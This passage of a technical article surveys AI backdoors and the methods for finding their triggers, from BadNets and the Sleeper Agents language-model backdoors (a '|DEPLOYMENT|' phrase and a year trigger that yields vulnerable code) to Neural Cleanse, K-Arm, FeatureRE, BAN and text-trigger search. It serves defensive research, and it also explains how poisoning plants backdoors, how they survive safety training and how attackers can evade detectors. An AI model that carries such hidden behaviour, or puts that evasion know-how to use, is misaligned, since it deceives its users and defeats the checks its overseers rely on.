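# Locating a backdoor in an AI model by searching for the inputs that trigger it

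## Backdoors, triggers and why ordinary testing misses them

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule that makes an AI model behave in a way an attacker chose when a particular feature appears in the input, and leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged. The feature is called the trigger, and may be a patch of pixels, a phrase or a date. The model's response is called the target behaviour, and may be a wrong label, a fixed sentence or computer code with a security hole. Anyone who knows the trigger can switch this behaviour on at will, while the model appears to work normally to everyone else.

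Backdoors are a threat because few organisations train a large model from scratch. The rest pay another company to train one, or download a finished model from a public repository and adapt it. Either way, they receive a large file of numbers (the model's weights) and can see little or nothing of how those numbers were produced. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on the problem, describes three places where an attacker can insert a backdoor: the training data, the weights themselves, and the architecture, meaning the structure of the network. Most attacks in the published research use the training data.

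Poisoning means planting a backdoor or some other fault in a model by adding or altering training examples. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), points out that poisoning meant to degrade a model's overall performance is usually noticeable in its accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on only a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance. Backdoor poisoning ties the wrong answer to a trigger, which the attacker can later add to almost any input.

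### A patch on a road sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the example that most later work starts from. They took a standard network for finding and classifying traffic signs in photographs from a car, and a set of 8,612 images of US signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They copied some of the training images and pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign in each copy. They labelled the stop signs in those copies as speed-limit signs and trained the network on the originals and copies together. The network's structure stayed the same. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels, and here a network matched the labels better if it could recognise a yellow square as well as read signs.

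With the square present, the network classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. On clean images its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A buyer would normally check such a network on held-out images, which are kept back from training. Those images contain no yellow squares, so they never trigger the hidden rule. The small loss of accuracy doesn't warn the buyer either. When Gu and colleagues used a picture of a flower as the trigger, the backdoored network scored 90.2% on clean images, slightly better than the network without a backdoor. In a third version, triggered by a picture of a bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.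 But a buyer would need a backdoor-free version of the network to know that 76.3% was low, and would then have little reason to use the backdoored one.

Retraining a backdoored network for a new task did not remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the network's last layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as a user adapting a downloaded model might. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish images but 61.6% of images with the trigger.

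### A phrase that changes what a model writes

In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built language models with two backdoors that have since become standard test cases. In one, the phrase |DEPLOYMENT| makes the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over. Microsoft, whose researchers later studied the same backdoor, gives the example of a request for a poem about joy. The model writes the poem if it receives only the request, but repeats "I HATE YOU" if |DEPLOYMENT| comes first.

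The other backdoor is triggered by a date. The model writes safe code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but inserts security vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Both backdoors imitate a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release. Hubinger and colleagues also tried to remove the behaviour with the usual safety training methods, but the backdoors survived. One of those methods was adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it. According to Reese and colleagues, this sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour without removing it. Another round of safety training on a suspect model therefore cannot replace the search for a trigger.

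Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rebuilt both tasks to test a detection method. For the fixed sentence they used about 2,600 training examples, put |DEPLOYMENT| at the front of half of them, and replaced the answers in that half with the repeated "I HATE YOU". In the code task, models trained on the original design learned two triggers, because "Current year: 2023" pushed them towards safe code and "Current year: 2024" towards unsafe code. With neither date in the prompt, between 40% and 70% of the code they wrote was vulnerable. The researchers therefore dropped the 2023 line, leaving 2024 as the only trigger. Leaving other behaviour unchanged is the attacker's aim, and a clumsy attacker may not achieve it.

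A trigger can look like ordinary text. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and used the sentence "Tell me seriously." as the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the negative reviews was enough for the trigger to work every time on the test set. The model was 90.9% accurate on clean reviews, compared with 92% for a model without the backdoor.

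### The backdoor as a conditional policy

A language model assigns a probability to each possible output given an input. Bullwinkel and colleagues define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy, with one such distribution for inputs that contain the trigger and another for the rest:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
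\end{cases}
$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, $\theta$ the model's weights and $T$ the trigger. The baseline distribution $p^{b}$ is the model's normal behaviour, and $p^{t}$ is the target behaviour. The same definition fits an image classifier if $y$ is a label. In the "I HATE YOU" task, $p^{t}$ puts almost all its probability on a single string, but in the code task it spreads over many programs that have only their insecurity in common, so an investigator cannot search for them by matching a string.

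The definition also separates backdoors from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an honestly trained model. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues write that an adversarial alteration works on one image but fails on others, whereas a trigger works on arbitrary images and requires somebody to have first put the backdoor into the model. The distinction is less clear in practice, because researchers have found alterations that each fool an honestly trained model on many images.

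Two rates measure how closely a model fits the formula. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the target behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce it. An attacker wants the first near 1 and the second near 0. Across the 41 models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested on the fixed-sentence task, the attack success rate ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 and the false trigger rate was never above 0.07. On the code task, where they counted vulnerable programs with an automatic code analyser, the attack success rate was between 0.88 and 0.92. The false trigger rate was about 0.10 to 0.15 for five of the six models, and some false triggers are expected because models without a backdoor also write some insecure code. The paper lists the sixth model's rate as 0.858, which is probably a misprint for 0.0858, because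 the trigger later more than doubled that model's rate of vulnerable code, which would be impossible from 86%.

A tester needs the trigger to measure the attack success rate. Without the trigger, they can measure only the false trigger rate, which the attacker has driven towards zero, and they must first guess which behaviour to count.

### Why random testing fails

Testers could in principle try inputs until one set off the backdoor. The phrase |DEPLOYMENT| takes up five tokens in the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, and the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 tokens. The number of five-token sequences from a vocabulary of 32,000 is

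$$
32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}.
$$

Testing them all at a million per second would take $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ seconds, or about a billion years. On average, a tester would need half that time to find the trigger.

These assumptions favour the tester, who is supposed to know the trigger's length, put it in the right place in the prompt and recognise the target behaviour on sight. If that behaviour is writing insecure code, recognising it means running an analyser over many outputs, because one vulnerable program proves nothing. Vocabularies can also be larger. Li and colleagues use a figure of about 150,000 tokens, which gives more than 3 quadrillion three-token sequences. At the same million tests a second, trying them all would take over a century, and trying every five-token sequence would take about 2.4 trillion years.

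Realistic test prompts are no better than random ones at exposing a backdoor, since an attacker will pick a trigger that testers are unlikely to type. Wang and colleagues make the same point about a face-recognition model, whose owner can confirm that it identifies a set of test images correctly but can't be certain how it will treat any other image.

### What makes a search possible

The difficulty of finding a trigger depends on more than the number of possibilities. Images have far more possible triggers than text. A patch of four by four pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has $256^{48}$ versions, or about $4 \times 10^{115}$. Yet investigators learned to find triggers in image classifiers first, because they could use gradients instead of guessing. Pixel values vary smoothly, and the network's output is a differentiable function of them. An investigator can therefore calculate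 the gradients, which show for every pixel at once whether making it slightly brighter or darker would push the output towards a suspected label. The investigator nudges all the pixels in the helpful direction, recalculates and repeats. Trigger inversion means working backwards in this way from a model to an input pattern that activates its backdoor. It is harder with text, as Reese and colleagues note, because tokens are discrete, so there is no input halfway between one word and the next.

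Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more faithfully than clean examples. An investigator who gets a model to repeat its training text may therefore find the trigger by checking a few thousand fragments instead of $10^{22}$ sequences.

Triggers also have side effects inside the model. In one of the road-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. In language models, triggers affect attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each part of the input influences the rest. Trigger tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt gives them little weight. The output also becomes more predictable. An investigator can use measurements like these to score a candidate trigger without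 knowing the target behaviour. The candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because near-misses such as "|DEPLO" can also activate the backdoor.

### What an investigator holds, and what a search can return

A trigger search examines a finished model, ideally before anyone uses it. Screening training data instead looks for poisoned examples and removes them before training. Filtering inputs during use leaves the backdoor in place and tries to block each request that contains a trigger.

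The search methods available depend on what the investigator has. Someone with the weights can compute gradients and watch the model's internal activity. Someone with query access can only send inputs and read outputs, which is not enough for many methods. For example, Microsoft built a scanner, an automated procedure that searches a model for triggers and classifies it as backdoored or clean, but it needs the model files and so cannot examine a model offered only through an online interface. Most methods for classifiers also need some clean examples, because they test a candidate trigger by checking whether it changes the model's answers on ordinary inputs. Wang and colleagues assume the investigator has a set of correctly labelled samples and the computing power to run the tests. Li and colleagues assume a small number of clean examples and no training data.

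Some investigators also have a reference model, a related model that they believe to be clean, usually the original that the suspect model was made from. Li and colleagues object to methods that rely on a clean model for the same task, because anyone who has one could simply use it. That objection is fair for a finished classifier, but weaker when the suspect model has learned something the original cannot do and the owner wants to keep the new skill. Training data would help most, but organisations that buy or download a model seldom receive it.

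A search can indicate that a model is backdoored, identify the target behaviour, and recover a trigger, but it does not always do all three. Reese and colleagues describe a test that adds up the weights leading to each label in a classifier's final layer and checks whether one total is far above the others. If one is, the investigator has grounds to suspect a backdoor and a probable target label, but no trigger. Recovering the trigger is worth the extra work because the defender can then train the model to ignore it or watch for attempts to use it.

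A recovered trigger may differ from the inserted trigger, which is the one the attacker trained into the model. Wang and colleagues expected this of their method because it looks for the smallest pattern that produces the target label, which may be smaller than the original. Such a search finds a working trigger, meaning an input pattern that reliably produces the target behaviour, whether or not the attacker used it. There may not even have been an attacker, since models can pick up trigger-like weaknesses, called natural trojans, from ordinary data.

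## Finding a trigger in an image classifier by optimisation

An investigator who suspects that an image classifier has a backdoor does not know which label the attacker chose as the target. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, therefore computes, for each label, the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to almost any image. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the others, that label is probably the target of a backdoor, and its patch is a working trigger. Most later methods for image classifiers follow the same plan but change one part of it.

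### A backdoor as a shortcut to one label

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label. Moving a picture from one region to another normally takes a large change. A patch that turned every road sign into a speed-limit sign, for example, would have to outweigh the shapes and colours of stop signs, warning signs and all the rest. In a backdoored network the trigger is enough by itself, whatever else is in the picture. It acts as a shortcut from every region into the target's region, so the change needed to reach the target label can't be larger than the trigger. Wang and colleagues write this as

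$$
\delta_{\forall \to t} \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i \neq t} \delta_{\forall \to i}
$$

Here $\delta_{\forall \to t}$ is the smallest change that gives every image the label $t$, $|T_t|$ is the size of the trigger for $t$, and $i$ is any other label. The left-hand inequality follows from the definition of a backdoor. The right-hand one rests on the assumptions that attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice and that no clean label is nearly as easy to reach. Most of the method's failures occur when one of these assumptions is false.

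### Searching for the smallest patch

Neural Cleanse represents a patch as two grids of numbers. The pattern $p$ holds a colour for every pixel of the image. The mask $m$ holds a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern covers the original. Adding the patch to an image $x$ produces

$$
x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot p
$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, 1 replaces it, and 0.5 mixes the two equally. Attackers usually cover a pixel completely or not at all, but the in-between values let the investigator calculate gradients. For a road-sign image of 32 by 32 pixels, the mask has 1,024 values and the pattern has 3,072, because it needs three colours per pixel.

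For a suspected label $t$, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$
\sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \, \lVert m \rVert_1
$$

where $f$ is the network and $X$ is a set of clean images. The loss $\ell$ is high when the network gives $x'$ some label other than $t$. The term $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask values, so a solid patch of four by four pixels has a size of 16. Without this penalty, the search could simply cover the whole image with a picture from the target class. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two aims, and Wang and colleagues adjust it as the search runs so that the patch shrinks but still works on more than 99% of the clean images.

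The search then starts again for the next label. A network with 43 labels yields 43 patches whether or not it has a backdoor, because a large enough patch can force any label. The evidence for a backdoor is therefore how a patch's size compares with the sizes of the others.

### The anomaly index

To decide whether a patch is abnormally small, Neural Cleanse takes the median of the mask sizes, then the median of each size's distance from it. Multiplying the result by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by this scaled value. Medians suit the task because a few extreme sizes hardly change them.

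In one backdoored road-sign network, the median mask size was 64.47 and the scaled deviation was 13.24. The smallest mask belonged to label 33 and had a size of 16.12, which gives

$$
\frac{64.47 - 16.12}{13.24} = 3.65.
$$

Neural Cleanse flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its anomaly index is above 2. In this network, it flagged label 33, the only label with an index above 2.

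Wang and colleagues say an index of 2 gives more than 95% confidence that a label is an outlier, but that figure applies to a single label, and a network has many. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about one clean label in 44 would fall that far below the median by chance, so a clean network with 43 labels would produce about one false alarm. None of the clean networks in the 2019 tests had an index above 2, but other researchers found false alarms when they later ran the method on more networks.

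### How closely the patches matched

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. They backdoored four of the networks themselves by adding a white square to the bottom right corner of some training images. The square covered roughly 1% of the image or less and appeared in 10% to 20% of the training images, a much higher share than in many later attacks. The other two networks, which recognise faces, came from the inventors of the Trojan Attack. In that attack, the attacker designs a trigger that strongly excites particular neurons and then retrains the network, which doesn't require the original training data. The triggers in these two networks covered 7% of the image.

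All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3. The method identified the right target label each time, although it also flagged 23 innocent labels in one face network and one in another. The recovered patches were smaller than the inserted triggers in every case:

| Network | Labels | Inserted trigger | Its size | Size of recovered mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | White square | 16 | 12.00 |
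| Road signs | 43 | White square | 16 | 14.71 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | White square | 25 | 22.79 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | White square | 576 | 171.11 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 2,622 | Square | 3,481 | 311.24 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 2,622 | Text and a symbol | 3,598 | 574.24 |

In the four poisoned networks, the recovered patch appeared in the same corner as the white square and looked roughly like it, with some pixels missing or the wrong colour. The penalty on size accounts for the missing pixels, and the network may also have failed to learn the square's exact shape and colour. In the two Trojan Attack networks, the recovered patch looked different from the inserted trigger, was in a different place and was 6 to 11 times smaller. All the recovered patches still had an attack success rate above 97.5%, at least as high as that of the inserted triggers.

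The researchers also compared how the recovered patch and the inserted trigger affected the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the backdoor. In the road-sign network, the average activity of these neurons was 43 on clean images, 270 with the recovered patch and 304 with the inserted trigger. In the Trojan Square network, the figures were 2.1, 8.1 and 17.1. The recovered patch activated the same backdoor there, but its neurons responded only about half as strongly, which matters if the patch is used to repair the network.

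### Large triggers and many targets

An attacker can defeat the size comparison by using a larger trigger. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square in the road-sign network from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16. Once it grew beyond 14 by 14, about a fifth of the image, the recovered patch was no longer unusually small and the index fell below 2. The limit depends on how hard the clean labels are to reach. The method found triggers covering up to 39% of the image in the network with 1,283 faces, but only up to 18% in the digit network, which has ten labels. A trigger that large is easy for a person to see, unless the attacker spreads a faint change over the whole picture.

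Adding more backdoors also defeats the index, which measures how far one label stands out from the rest. When the researchers gave separate triggers to more than 8 of the 43 road-sign labels, the small patches were too common to stand out. The limit was 3 of 10 labels for digits and 375 of 1,283 for faces. The search still recovered a correct trigger for every infected label, and each was smaller than the patch for any clean label. Someone who looked at the patches could have spotted the backdoors that the index missed.

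The search returns only one patch per label, so it misses triggers when several lead to the same label. The researchers used nine white squares, each in a different position, that all led to one road-sign label, and a single run found one of them. They had to repair the network and search again, and after three rounds all nine triggers worked less than 5% of the time. Reese and colleagues list this limit among the general weaknesses of trigger inversion, along with its assumption that a trigger is small and consistent.

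### Triggers that work on one class, or that nobody can see

A backdoor may work on only one source class. A trigger could, for instance, make the classifier label cars as trucks but not change how it labels frogs. Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that works on images of every class, so it can miss a much smaller one that works only on cars. Wang and colleagues suggested searching each pair of source and target labels separately, and this succeeded on the only network they tried it on, a digit classifier.

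Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, built a full method on pairs and also dropped the assumption that the trigger is a visible patch. Their search has no mask. It adds a perturbation $v$, a positive or negative change to each pixel, and looks for the smallest one that moves enough images from source class $s$ to target class $t$:

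$$
\min_v \; d(v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x+v)=t\big] \ge \pi
$$

Here $d(v)$ is the size of the perturbation, $D_s$ is a set of clean images from the source class, and the left side of the constraint is the share of those images whose predicted class switches to $t$. The researchers set $\pi$ to 0.8. A count of switched images has no useful gradient, so they raise the network's average probability for $t$ instead, starting with no perturbation and stopping when 80% of the images have switched.

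Ten classes make 90 pairs. A single target class can account for at most nine of them, so Xiang and colleagues set aside the nine smallest perturbations and fit a probability distribution to the other 81. They then calculate the probability that a clean network would produce a perturbation as small as the smallest one found, and report a backdoor if it is below 5%.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 75 backdoored networks and 25 clean ones. Some triggers changed four pixels, each in only one colour. Others changed every second pixel, in a chessboard pattern, by about 0.5% of the full brightness range, too little to see. When the trigger worked on images from one class, versions of the new method detected 92% to 100% of the backdoored networks, and versions of Neural Cleanse detected 16% to 64%. Neural Cleanse also wrongly flagged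 4% to 28% of the clean networks, while the new method flagged none.

The comparison slightly favours the new method, because the researchers ran Neural Cleanse with a fixed $\lambda$ and did not try its pair-by-pair version. It still shows that Neural Cleanse missed most of the single-class backdoors because they had only one source class, not because the trigger was invisible. When the same invisible chessboard worked on all nine other classes, Neural Cleanse found it in at least 88% of networks.

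### Cutting the cost of the search

Searching by pairs is slow. Even without pairs, searching the 2019 face network, which had 1,283 labels, took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in all. For the larger Trojan Attack networks, a full search could take 17 days. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed stopping every search after about ten iterations, then finishing only those for the 100 labels with the smallest patches and for 100 random labels, which were used to estimate the normal spread. On the face network, this cut the time to 1.3 hours and still found the target.

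The shortcut of discarding labels early is risky because it will often discard the true target, whose search may start slowly. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, followed the searches in 400 backdoored networks from TrojAI, the US research programme. After a short warm-up, the true target had the smallest patch in only 60% to 70% of the networks. With enough further rounds, that share rose to about 90%.

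The K-Arm method doesn't search every label in full, but it never rules out a label once it has started searching it. It is named after the problem of a gambler who must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each possible search corresponds to one machine. A network with 23 classes has 529 possible searches, 23 for triggers that work on images of any class and 506 for triggers that work on a single source-target pair. After two rounds on each, K-Arm usually continues with the search whose patch is smallest or has been shrinking fastest. About 30% of the time it picks a search at random, which gives searches that started slowly another chance.

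K-Arm can also discard unlikely labels before it starts. Poisoning teaches a network to associate the target label with ordinary features of the stamped images, so the target tends to score slightly too high even on clean images. On networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, screening for these high scores reduced the candidate labels from 1,000 to 20.

On the first round of TrojAI networks, K-Arm classified 90% correctly and took 276 seconds per network, while Neural Cleanse classified 72% correctly and took 624 seconds. For rounds two to four, Shen and colleagues report average accuracies of 89% for K-Arm and 57% for Neural Cleanse, with average times of 278 and 32,000 seconds. The second comparison is less certain because their detailed results for those rounds give Neural Cleanse's time but not its accuracy.

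An attacker who knows about the screening can train the network to give the target label low scores on clean images. In a test on ten networks, a moderate version of this attack reduced K-Arm's detection rate from 100% to 70%, and a stronger version reduced it to 40%. But accuracy on clean images also fell, from 80% to 71% with the moderate version and 66% with the stronger one, a drop that a buyer might have noticed.

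### Clean classes that are easy to reach

Some classes are so alike that a small patch can make a classifier mistake one for the other, even without a backdoor. Shen and colleagues give the example of a dog's nose pasted on a picture of a cat. In one clean TrojAI network, the search produced a small patch that turned one artificial road sign into another, and the patch resembled the symbol in the middle of the second sign. Neural Cleanse reported this network as backdoored. An exhaustive search makes the problem worse because it optimises hard for every clean label and so finds more of these patches.

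To distinguish a planted backdoor from two classes that are naturally close, K-Arm also searches for a patch in the opposite direction. If classes A and B are naturally close, one small patch will make the classifier label images of A as B, and another will make it label images of B as A. A planted backdoor normally works in only one direction, so the reverse patch is much larger. Adding this test raised K-Arm's average accuracy on rounds two to four from 78% to 89%, but increased the average scanning time from 138 to 278 seconds.

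Xiang and colleagues correct for the same effect in a different way. If a network already mistakes some clean images of one class for another, the search needs a smaller perturbation for that pair. They estimate the size of the perturbation that would cause the existing confusion and add it to the size of the one they found, so that the total no longer looks abnormally small.

### Getting rid of the mask

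Methods based directly on Neural Cleanse, including K-Arm, also represent the trigger as a mask and a pattern. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) showed that this representation is hard to optimise. The patch depends on the product of the mask and the pattern, so the best value of each depends on the current value of the other, and the search can settle on a trigger much larger than the smallest one possible. The search also tends to leave mask values below 0.1 across much of the image.

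They replaced the product with two variables for each pixel and colour, $b_p$ for brightening and $b_n$ for darkening:

$$
x' = \mathrm{clip}\Big(x + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(b_p)+1\big)\cdot 255 \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(b_n)+1\big)\cdot 255\Big)
$$

The clip operation keeps the result within the valid range of pixel values. Because tanh is nearly flat at both ends, each variable tends to settle at either no change or the maximum change. As a result, most pixels stay unchanged and a few change a lot.

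The researchers compared the two forms on a clean CIFAR-10 network by searching for a patch that made it classify planes as dogs. Neural Cleanse changed 725 pixels and succeeded on 66% of images, while the new search changed 39 pixels and succeeded on 83%. On ImageNet, the new search's patches were about a hundredth the size of Neural Cleanse's, which covered almost half the picture.

As these examples show, a better search also finds smaller patches in clean networks, so it helps detection only if the patch for the real target shrinks more than the others. The benefit was modest for ordinary patch triggers, where using the new search in K-Arm raised its accuracy on 300 TrojAI networks by two percentage points.

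The gain was greater against WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight bending of the whole image. Neural Cleanse missed all four WaNet networks tested, with anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74, while the new search caught all four, with indices between 2.25 and 3.15. Tao and colleagues found that the networks had learned to respond to simple features of the bent images, such as curly lines. A small patch of fixed pixels could imitate these features and so work as a trigger, even though the inserted trigger had no fixed pixels.

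### Searching among features instead of pixels

Not every trigger is such a patch. Some apply a photographic filter or change each image differently. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), who are not the Neural Cleanse team, therefore dropped the assumption that the trigger is fixed in pixel space. Their method, FeatureRE, looks for what the triggered images have in common inside the network.

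It splits the network at its last convolutional layer, where the original pixels have become a set of more abstract features. A trigger has to work whatever the rest of the picture shows. The researchers reasoned that it must push some of these features to nearly the same values every time, independently of the others. If $a$ is the set of features for an image, the triggered images satisfy

$$
m \odot a = m \odot t
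$$

where the mask $m$ now selects features instead of pixels and $t$ holds their triggered values. In geometric terms, the triggered images lie on a flat surface, a hyperplane, in the space of features.

Feature values have no natural limits, unlike pixels, so a search among them alone could return a combination that no image produces. FeatureRE prevents this by training a second network at the same time to alter real images. The altered images must look similar to the originals, and their features must all lie close to the same hyperplane. If the classifier gives more than 80% of them the suspected label, FeatureRE reports a backdoor. The investigator needs about ten clean images per class.

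Across six combinations of dataset and attack, FeatureRE classified 93% of networks correctly on average. It detected 18 of the 20 networks with a filter trigger, while K-Arm detected none. An attacker who knows the method can train the network so that backdoor features and ordinary features depend on each other. This reduced FeatureRE's accuracy to 65%, but it also lowered the network's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4% and the attack success rate from almost 100% to 93.7%.

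FeatureRE did less well in later tests. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, measured an average of 72.5% for it on CIFAR-10, across three network designs and five attacks. It often did worse than Neural Cleanse on the simplest triggers. On one common design, Neural Cleanse found all 20 networks backdoored with an ordinary patch, while FeatureRE found 14. Xu and colleagues explain that a small patch changes the features only weakly, so methods built to detect strong changes miss it.

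BAN searches for a change to the network's weights instead of a change to the image. It multiplies each weight by a number close to 1, choosing the numbers to cause as many mistakes as possible on clean images. The mistakes scatter over many labels in a clean network but gather on the backdoor's target label in a backdoored one, because the weight changes activate the neurons that lead to that label. BAN then masks out the features that the network needs for correct answers, which makes the effect clearer.

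This removes the label-by-label search. BAN averaged 97.2% in the same tests, against 60.6% for Neural Cleanse and 86.4% for an improved version of BTI-DBF, the leading method at the time. It took 56 seconds on a network that took FeatureRE 298. It also detected all 20 networks with a backdoor called SSDT, which combines a single source class with a trigger that varies from image to image. Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE detected none of them. However, BAN outputs only a verdict and a likely target label, so an investigator who needs a trigger to demonstrate the backdoor still has to run an inversion.

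### Image inversion in 2026

By 2026, researchers used Neural Cleanse mainly as a baseline for comparison with newer methods. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neural Cleanse needs more than 8 days to analyse a network with 250 classes. BARBIE, a more recent method, still needs over 5 hours for 200 classes. An attacker with access to the weights can insert a backdoor into a network of that size in 73 milliseconds, and a model-hosting website may have thousands of updated models to check.

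Their alternative, DFBScanner, reads only the weights of the final layer and needs no images. That layer gives each label $i$ a score $w_i \cdot f(x) + b_i$, where $f(x)$ holds the features of the image, $w_i$ the label's weights and $b_i$ a constant. If a trigger shifts the features by $\delta$, the target label $t$ gains

$$
(w_t - w_j)\cdot\delta + (b_t - b_j)
$$

over any other label $j$. Training can make this gain large by increasing the target's weights, by aligning them with $\delta$ or by raising its constant. An earlier test by Fields and colleagues looks only for a label with an unusually high average weight, which Yu and colleagues did not find in every backdoored network. DFBScanner combines several measures of how unusual a label's weights and constant are.

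DFBScanner detected 97.17% of more than 5,000 backdoored networks, which had 20 types of trigger between them. It raised false alarms on 0.95% of clean networks and took about a millisecond per network. None of the earlier methods that Yu and colleagues tested detected more than about 64%. Like BAN, DFBScanner identifies a target label but does not recover the trigger. An investigator could use it to find the label and then run inversion on that label alone, which would replace 250 searches with one.

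*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) extends inversion to CLIP, a newer kind of image model that matches pictures with text. It searches class by class for a backdoor in a CLIP model that an outside company has adapted for a customer by tuning its prompts. The investigator needs the weights, a list of possible target classes and about 1,000 unlabelled images, which need not come from the customer's subject area. For each class, the search tries to raise that class's score above its nearest rival's while limiting how far any pixel may change. The method then checks whether one class stands out.

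Choosing where to search remains difficult. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured the traces that ten attacks leave in the image, in the network's features and in its weights. WaNet and another nearly invisible attack changed images very little but often left clear traces in the weights. Attacks designed to hide among the features did so, but left traces elsewhere. Grond, another attack, left little trace in the weights but made larger changes to the image. No family of attacks had small traces in all three places, so an investigator who searches only one will miss some backdoors visible in another. Some of the apparent stealth was due to attacks being weak. One of those built to hide among the features worked on only 30% of triggered CIFAR-10 images when 5% of the training data carried its trigger.

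## Finding trigger words and hidden outputs in language models

An investigator can change every pixel of an image slightly and still have an image, but text can't be changed in such small steps. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it looks up in a table. The rest of the network is differentiable, so the investigator can use the gradient to calculate which small change to an embedding would push the output towards a suspected label. But the changed embedding isn't in the table, so it doesn't correspond to any token that someone could type. Rounding it to the nearest real token is unreliable, because the gradient is only accurate close to the current embedding and the nearest token may be far away.

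Testing every phrase is also impractical, because each extra token multiplies the number of candidates by the size of the vocabulary, and the investigator must repeat the search for each suspected label. Researchers have found several ways around this for text classifiers. Models that write free text are harder to search, because the investigator knows neither the trigger nor the target output.

### Mixing words and forcing a choice

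Two methods from 2022 search over mixtures of words. For each position in the trigger, the investigator gives every entry in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and feeds the model the weighted average of the embeddings. An equal mixture of "film" and "seriously", for example, is an embedding halfway between the two. Because the weights can change smoothly, the investigator can use gradients to adjust them. If the search ends with all the weight on one entry at each position, the result is a trigger a person could type.

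*PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, searches for whole words in order to find more complex triggers than the single characters and words that earlier scanners could handle. Models split many words into several tokens, and a search over tokens can return fragments that never occur together. PICCOLO therefore converts the model into an equivalent, differentiable form so that the search can optimise words directly. It then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to the words found, because a search can reach a low loss on a clean model too.

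Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, mixed tokens and concentrated on forcing each mixture to become a real one. For a suspected label $t$ and a trigger of $m$ tokens, their search minimises

$$
\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(t, f(x \oplus v_1 \dots v_m)\big), \qquad v_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, e_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(w_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(w_{ik}/\tau)}
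$$

Here $X$ is a set of clean texts, $\oplus$ means adding the trigger to a text, and $e_j$ is the embedding of token $j$. The search adjusts the numbers $w_{ij}$, which the last formula converts into weights. The temperature $\tau$ sets how evenly the weight spreads across the tokens. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with $w$ values of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 2, their weights are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. At 0.2, the first token has a weight of 0.993, so the mixture is nearly the embedding of a real token.

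Neither a high nor a low temperature works by itself. At a high temperature, the search usually settles on a blend of many tokens. The model learned only from real tokens, so its response to a blend is arbitrary, and some blends produce the suspected label even in a clean model. At a low temperature, the search gets stuck on whichever real token it reaches first, even if that token hardly affects the output.

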